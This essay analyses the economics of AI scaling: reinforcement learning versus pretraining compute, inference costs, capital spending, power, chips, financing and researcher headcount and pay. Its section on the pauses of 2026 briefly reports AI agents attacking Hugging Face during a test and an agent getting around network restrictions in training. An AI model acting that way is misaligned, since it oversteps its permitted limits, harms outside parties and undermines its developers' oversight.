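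OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, too many experiments and more post-training data than the company had. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, so OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The smaller final run therefore doesn't show that OpenAI needed less compute overall, or that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping.

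### Why the fast phase ends

Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started as a tiny part of the budget. In the table, pretraining stays at 100 units while reinforcement learning grows tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2× |

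If accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by 9%, while going from 10% to parity raises it by about 82%. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning would go from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months, and the next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5 within four months. The largest training runs had been growing only about fivefold a year. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute to last not much more than another year, and OpenAI's next flagship model to go back to using more training compute.

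Developers reached parity between reinforcement learning and pretraining compute at different times. Based on figures from Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A chart xAI published in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached parity. Ord estimates that by November 2025 reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million.

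### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

A plausible cause of the slow returns is how little information a model receives per FLOP in reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that it is less than a ten-thousandth of what the model receives in pretraining. A model learns from every token it reads in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

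Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the improvement between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute achieves the same improvement. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take a million times more compute. Ord calculates that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

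This calculation combines several rough exchange rates, one of them from a study of board games. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In the simple model above, Ord's figures make b one third of a, so the best share for reinforcement learning is a quarter of training compute instead of half. Even so, when pretraining got 100 times as much compute as reinforcement learning, an extra dollar spent on reinforcement learning would have improved performance about 33 times as much as one spent on pretraining. Moving compute to reinforcement learning was a good decision on either estimate, and the estimates differ mainly in how much to move.

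Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 from reinforcement learning that takes little compute. The best ECI scores have since kept rising at about their earlier pace. This doesn't refute him, because outsiders can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, pretraining and longer thinking.

Ord worries more about the cost of using the models. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it probably came from and found that most of the improvement required chains of thought about 30 times longer. Reinforcement learning may have added only 1% to the cost of training such early reasoning models, but developers pay for training once, while longer thinking raises the cost of every use. Ord argues that if reinforcement learning gets too expensive to scale, most further gains from this approach will have to come from even longer thinking.

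### The cost of long tasks

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, but not what the attempts cost. Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this cost may be growing exponentially too. Over seven years, the number of parameters in AI systems grew about 4,000-fold and tokens per task about 100,000-fold, though efficiency gains offset some of the expense. If the tasks AI can complete get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, its cost relative to human labour stays the same. If costs rise faster than task length, AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) could become capable of jobs that are too expensive to give them.

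Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't increased as models have improved. If a person earns $100 an hour, that is $3 for a one-hour task and $30 for a ten-hour task, so the cost grows in proportion to the work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this growth from spending more on the same task, which can't continue indefinitely without making AI too expensive to be useful. Even if the 3% leaves out failed attempts, including them at a 50% success rate would only raise it to about 6%.

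### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that extra inference often seems the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it disputes that the cost of a given capability stays high.

Developers can cut the cost of a given result by training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teaching models to think more concisely and running them on better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the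 cost of a given result generally falls very roughly five to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because very small models may never become good agents, and models trained to imitate others tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000 because it comes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. A later version of the o1 charts confirms the hundredfold range, so the missing figures are a weaker objection than the sparse data. Better methods matter more than either objection. Khatri and colleagues' recipe produced more than twice the slope of a common older method, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If OpenAI doubled the slope of o1's training curve, the factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100,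 the same as for inference.

### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends. They multiplied the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

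| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching a given score fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so new capabilities got cheaper fastest. Stronger competition and cheaper chips caused some of the overall decline. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

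Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning, which outweighed the fall in token prices. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the total cost rises tenfold. The next table uses made-up numbers to show the price of any given level of performance falling tenfold a year, while each new record costs three times as much as the previous one did when it was set.

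| Performance level | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of year 0 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Record of year 1 | not available | $30 | $3 |
| Record of year 2 | not available | not available | $90 |

After two years, a user who is content with the original level of performance pays a hundredth of the original price, as Epoch AI describes, while one who always wants the best model pays nine times the original price, as Ord describes.

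Higher spending also makes progress on benchmarks look faster. Among models that offered the best performance at their price, Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA-Diamond scores improved about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. The same adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set records, but seven is too few to be conclusive. The effect of cost was smaller in mathematics and software, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved models there without making each answer more expensive.

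These price trends depend on developers getting enough chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that demand from AI agents could soon exceed the supply. The best models would then cost more to use, and everyday users would turn to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to quickly match today's frontier models.

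## How money becomes compute, and what limits it

The compute a developer can devote to a purpose, such as training a model, is the product of three factors:

compute for a purpose = dollars spent × operations per dollar × share given to that purpose

Growth in the three factors also multiplies. If a company triples its budget, a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations as the year before, and training's share of the budget falls by a tenth, training compute grows about 3.6-fold.

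### Spending and better chips

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Epoch AI attributes this growth to more chips, longer runs and faster chips.

| Factor | Yearly growth | Share of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69× | 40% |
| Length of a run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares add up to 100% because they compare logarithms. The three rates multiply to only 3.6 because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some models.

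Developers pay for both more chips and longer runs, which together raised the number of chip-hours in a training run about 2.6-fold a year. Training costs grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report on whether current trends can last until the end of the decade. Spending accounts for 73% of the growth in training compute if it is measured by the growth in chip-hours, and 64% if it is measured by the growth in cost. Better chips explain most of the rest.

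Faster chips also cost more, so operations per dollar have improved more slowly than speed. Epoch AI puts the improvement at 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, it takes nearly eight years for a dollar to buy ten times as much compute. Operation counts understate the recent gains for inference, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute.

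Longer runs can't contribute for much longer. A run that starts early uses older methods and older chips, so a rival that starts later can overtake it. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. For a fixed release date, the effective compute of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure and expects training runs to reach it around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length has recently grown 1.4-fold a year. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

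### What a laboratory uses its compute for

The best public evidence on a laboratory's compute budget comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI was spending $3 billion that year on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated research compute at $2 billion and total R&D compute at about $5 billion. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research.

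Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released around that time. The largest run was probably GPT-4.5's, which used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges, such as 63,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $360 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending. The rest went to running experiments, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

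Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs with the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

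where speed is in FLOP per second and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. A run of 10^24 FLOP on the H800, a chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per hour. Within the ranges that Denain and Wu considered plausible, the same run could cost anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
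|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share is about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosure covers only the compute it bought from others. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's share fits this idea better than Z.ai's, but three companies are too few to test it.

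Databases of AI models usually record only the compute of final runs, so they miss most of what developers spend on research. They can also misstate how fast that spending grows. A developer that raises final runs' share of its spending from 10% to 20% doubles its published training compute without buying more chips, and has less left for experiments. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Cunningham and colleagues count the division of laboratories' R&D budgets among the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI progress.

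The split of compute between research and customers also changes. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, more than twice what it spent in 2024. R&D took nearly three quarters of its cloud compute spending in 2024 but, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), only about half of its compute in 2025. If half the compute cost half the money, R&D spending rose only about 1.6-fold, to $8 billion, slightly less than the projected $9 billion.

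### Capital expenditure

OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. They rent most of them from cloud companies, which pay for chips and buildings up front and recover the money over several years. This up-front spending is called capital expenditure, or capex. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, do most of it.

Analysts' average forecast of their AI capex for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet (2026) put the five companies' capex above $690 billion for their 2026 financial years, which don't all match the calendar year. In the United States, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

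Epoch AI's analysis, reported by The Decoder, found that capex has been growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before investment, has been growing about 23%. In June Epoch AI expected capex to overtake cash flow in the third quarter, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that it had already done so in the second. Amazon's cash flow after capex was $1.2 billion in the 12 months to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%. The companies remain very profitable, but they now need outside money to keep expanding at this pace.

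### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have published its computing capacity over time, which it measures in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt could power roughly 800,000 average American homes. The table combines OpenAI's disclosures with the forecasts in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Basis |
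|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | disclosure |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | disclosure |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | disclosure |
| 2026 | 5–6 GW | outside forecasts |
| 2027 | "low double-digit" GW | OpenAI's internal forecast |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, faster than its power use, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If the 2027 figure means 12 GW, power use would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold a year before that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

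OpenAI's longer-term ambitions have varied more. In early 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief. The later Stargate project has a budget of $500 billion. In spring 2026 Epoch AI expected Stargate to exceed 9 GW by 2029. At that time only 0.3 GW was operating, in Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites were under construction.

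These plans need far more capital than OpenAI's annual compute bill suggests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt costs up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Stargate's budget works out to about $55 billion per gigawatt. Going from 1.9 to 12 GW in two years would therefore cost about $500 billion, and other companies would provide most of it. The total is about a third of what the hyperscalers would spend in two years at their 2026 rate.

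### Power

The largest training runs drew more than 0.1 gigawatts of power in 2025, and their demand had been growing 2.1-fold a year. *AI in 2030* calculates that they would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which only the largest power stations produce.

The world could supply that much electricity. AI data centres would use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 if AI's power use grows 1.6-fold a year, and about 2.4% if it doubles every year. The hard part is delivering so much power to one place in time. Developers can build off-grid power, using either gas generators or solar panels with batteries. They can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra.

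Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's satellite and permit data show that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold a year). Epoch AI also reports that record computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). Power looks more likely to delay projects and add to their cost than to set a fixed ceiling this decade, although *AI in 2030* says that training runs beyond a few gigawatts may prove too hard to organise by 2030.

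### Chips and memory

A laboratory's computing power can grow faster than world chip production only while its share of the world's chips is rising. By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Together they used less than half of the chips that were running.

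This leaves room for growth, but not for long. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years, and reaches 80% in under five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world total. If other frontier laboratories also expand, they reach this limit sooner.

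Chip supply is already tight. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. In 2025, factories had enough capacity to make the processors but were short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and of advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. Spending more on chips doesn't relieve such a shortage immediately, and may only raise prices until suppliers expand.

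New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are expanding. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

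### Construction times

Larger amounts of compute take longer to add. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated how long a laboratory must wait between planning an investment in compute and using that compute.

| Investment by one laboratory | Main constraint | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
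| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new, advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho reason that investors won't commit to a thousandfold increase at once because the returns are too uncertain. They will fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. If every tenfold step also adds a year of waiting, growth slows. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. By simple extrapolation, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until about 2035.

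The estimate of a year per step is rough, and Edelman and Ho think the true effect could be much smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas projects of that size typically take up to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money.

Spending since then has not slowed. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 would be about three times its 2025 spending, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in Edelman and Ho's extrapolation. Investors have also committed money before seeing returns, as Anthropic's financing shows. But the waits for chip factories are the longest in the table, and no laboratory has yet tested this limit on its own. All laboratories share the same few factories, so their combined orders could reach the limit well before any single company spends $300 billion.

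### Who lends the money

Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project.

Most of it pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company that exists only for this deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments service the debt, and the lenders can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom also promises to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt carries 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion carries 8.5%. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

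Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with a combined 1.43 GW of power for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. Having several developers build at the same time also shortens the wait.

Repaying $34.5 billion over five years would take about $7 billion a year before interest. That is most of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but only about 15% of the $47 billion it reached by May 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028.

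This financing is also vulnerable to a sharp fall in demand for AI. Lenders put up $4.5 billion on Anthropic's credit and the equipment alone, but most of the financing came with a guarantee from a supplier that profits from the sale. In a downturn, Anthropic might struggle to pay at the same time as used chips lost value and the guarantors' own sales suffered. Lenders have not yet been through such a downturn. The Information already describes capital as the primary bottleneck, and cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, which could require nearly $7 trillion.

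### How long spending can multiply

Total AI capex will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, or almost 1% of world output. The number of years until it reaches a share s is

years = ln(s / 1%) ÷ ln(g / 1.05)

where g is the yearly growth factor of spending, and 1.05 assumes that world output grows 5% a year in money terms. The table uses three growth rates. The slowest is that of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow and the middle one that of their recent capex. The fastest is roughly what it would take to keep compute growing fourfold a year once laboratories can't increase their share of the world's chips, since 4 ÷ 1.35 is about 3.

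| Yearly growth of spending | Years to 2% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23× | 4.4 | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| 1.7× | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 3× | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

If AI capex keeps growing at its recent 70% a year, it would reach 5% of world output around the end of 2029 and 10% in 2031. Whether spending gets that high depends on how much AI earns. In GATE, an economic model in which enough compute can eventually automate all work, the optimal choice is to invest $25 trillion immediately, but Edelman and Ho consider this result dubious. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

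Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the amount of compute added each year has long grown 2.5-fold a year, and spending then freezes while chips keep improving 1.35-fold a year and none wear out. The total stock would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, before settling towards 1.35-fold. But on a logarithmic scale, compute would soon be growing less than half as fast as before, which matters for forecasts that tie capability to compute.

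### The case for continued growth to 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year, so that the largest models of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as those of 2025. The hardware for such a model would cost about $200 billion. If AI companies' revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the expense.

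The financial part of this case has become stronger. The hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 is more than three times the cost of that cluster, although most of it is for other uses. The main doubt in the report about investment was whether companies would keep increasing it after 2028, and the arithmetic above supports worrying about that period.

The share of the world's chips that a single run needs is a tighter constraint. The report estimates that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of installed AI capacity while it was running, and projects that this capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. Over five years, capacity would then grow about 64-fold while training compute grew a thousandfold. If runs didn't get longer, a single run would occupy about 39% of the world's capacity in 2030. If capacity tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the run would occupy about 10%. The trend to 2030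 is therefore possible in both cases, but in the first it could continue for less than two more years, even if a run used every AI chip in the world.

### The pauses of 2026

*AI in 2030* also names regulation and other collective decisions among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend. In 2026 developers themselves paused some training for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run, and the company paused all other training with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume only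 when it was confident in additional safeguards.

More money or chips would have shortened these pauses only by helping to build the safeguards. The pauses were also expensive. OpenAI's compute budget of $50 billion a year comes to nearly $1 billion a week, although during a pause the company can use idle training chips to serve customers or run permitted experiments. If training compute quadruples every year, a two-week delay leaves a developer about 5% below the level it would otherwise have reached on a given date, and a three-month delay leaves it about 30% below.

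## Researchers: numbers, pay and movement between laboratories

Frontier AI companies have grown from small startups into organisations with thousands of full-time employees, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Their compute has grown even faster. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online essay, uses Epoch AI's staff data to put headcount growth at 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in compute spending at threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

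| Company | Yearly growth of staff | Yearly growth of compute spending | Growth of spending per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7× | 3× | 1.8× |
| Anthropic | 3× | 4× | 1.3× |

The ratios in the last column are rough, because the staff figures end in 2025 and the compute figures in late 2026. Including the yearly 1.35-fold improvement in operations per dollar, compute per employee has grown about 2.4-fold a year at OpenAI and 1.8-fold at Anthropic.

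If OpenAI and Anthropic stayed on their hiring trends, they would have 7,400 and 14,000 employees in 2027. The same trends imply that they had about 2,600 and 1,600 in 2025, together roughly double their combined staff a year earlier. Google DeepMind had about 6,700 employees and was growing 1.4-fold a year, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. The data on Meta's AI division, xAI and DeepSeek were too sparse to show a trend, but each had fewer people than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

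These counts are uncertain. Market-research firms' figures for OpenAI's headcount are about twice those in the press reports that Epoch AI uses, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher numbers. Google DeepMind's figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's because, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, many OpenAI employees do support work, while people with the same jobs at Google may not count as AI staff.

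### What staff cost

Staff account for roughly a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compared the costs of staff and compute, including compute for experiments, for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total if pay included company shares, and 21% to 33% if it didn't. The 49% figure was for Gemini Ultra and is probably unusually high.

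Staff's share of the cost changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI credited 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, so the number doubled each year for three and a half years. Hardware costs rose faster, from $4 million to $90 million, or about 2.4-fold a year. For staff's share to stay level, the cost per contributor must have roughly doubled over the whole period. Higher pay could explain this, but so could contributors spending more of their time on the project.

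In 2022 OpenAI projected costs of $89 million for staff, about 16% of all its projected costs, and $416 million for computing and data, according to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025). A company's total compute bill includes the cost of serving customers, and the staff figure may leave out pay in shares.

The staff share of spending indicates how much hiring adds to research effort, because research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by spending. Suppose staff get a third of the weight and compute the rest. At OpenAI's rates of 1.7-fold growth in staff and about fourfold growth in compute, hiring would supply about a sixth of the growth in research effort. At Anthropic's rates, it would supply about a quarter. Both figures assume that the weights stay fixed as compute per person rises, but the weights may change if researchers and compute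 can't easily replace each other.

### What headcounts leave out

Much recent hiring is for jobs outside research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the open positions at the leading laboratories in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of these jobs involve helping customers use AI in their businesses.

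Google DeepMind, which can leave most sales to the rest of Google, has a different mix of job openings. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, found that 36% of DeepMind's openings were in research and 6% in sales. It put sales at around 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though the exact shares depend on how and when someone counts.

Job postings don't show who already works at a company, and one posting can lead to ten hires or none. But they suggest that total staff can grow much faster than research staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers. If it triples in size and 12% of its 2,000 new employees do research, it will have 640 researchers, only 1.6 times as many as before. Studies that measure research labour by total headcount usually have to ignore this difference. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an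 Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), for example, assumes that the ratio of research staff to other staff stays constant.

New employees also take time to become productive. At a company whose headcount triples every year, at least two thirds of the staff have been there for less than a year. While headcount keeps growing at the same rate, this delay lowers output per employee but doesn't change how fast total output grows. The delay matters more when the pace of hiring changes. After a hiring freeze, for instance, output would keep rising for a while as recent recruits learned their jobs.

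Headcounts also treat all researchers as equally productive. Suppose 10 people in a laboratory of 100 produce half of its useful results. If the laboratory doubles its staff but can hire only people like the other 90, its output rises by 56%, not 100%. Researchers' pay is the best evidence that laboratories believe in such differences.

### What pay reveals about scarcity

A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The equivalent role at DeepSeek pays $100,000 to $200,000. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high.

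Offers to the most sought-after researchers are far larger. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the money wasn't simply a signing bonus. $100 million would pay about 70 junior researchers for four years. A company that would rather hire one person for that sum must believe that no number of ordinary recruits could do the same work, or that the person brings something else of value.

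Large compute budgets make such beliefs more plausible. OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, so a researcher paid $25 million a year would cover their cost by making that compute 0.05% more productive. In 2022, when OpenAI's budget for computing and data was $416 million, the same researcher would have needed to improve productivity by 6%. Top pay can therefore rise because compute budgets have grown, even if good researchers are no scarcer.

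Pay is also an imperfect guide to what a researcher adds to the whole field. A company that hires from a rival learns about the rival's methods and sets the rival back. Both benefits are worth money to the company, but neither makes AI research as a whole more productive. In the short run, a bidding war among laboratories mostly moves experts between them, although high pay may attract more people to the field over several years.

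### Movement between companies and countries

Experienced researchers have also left the large laboratories to start their own. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab, whose chief scientist, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI. Sutskever leads Safe Superintelligence. Such companies can have well-known leaders but few other veterans. The forecasting company FutureSearch could confirm only about five to nine people at Thinking Machines who had held senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

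Researchers who move take ideas with them, which helps laboratories with little compute to catch up but also helps those with more. Epoch AI notes that some researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company with far less compute, while others leave universities for industry. The best-funded laboratories also follow published research, so they can use ideas from people they never hired.

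Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay in the United States, and Epoch AI suggests that higher pay is part of the reason. Immigration law limits how many can come. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers at companies. The United States grants at most 85,000 new ones a year and holds a lottery when employers request more. In September 2025 the government also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for workers abroad. A frontier laboratory can easily afford the fee for a researcher, but paying it doesn't improve the odds in the lottery. Universities are exempt from the cap, but the fee is much harder for them to afford.

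Visa limits affect American laboratories more than they affect the world's supply of researchers. A researcher who can't move to California may work for DeepSeek or another laboratory instead. Global progress would slow only to the extent that they have less compute or less capable colleagues than they would have had in the United States.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, is the usual example of good researchers making up for a lack of compute. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts that in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models and of the equipment to make them. DeepSeek nevertheless released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. R1 came close to OpenAI's models on some benchmarks.

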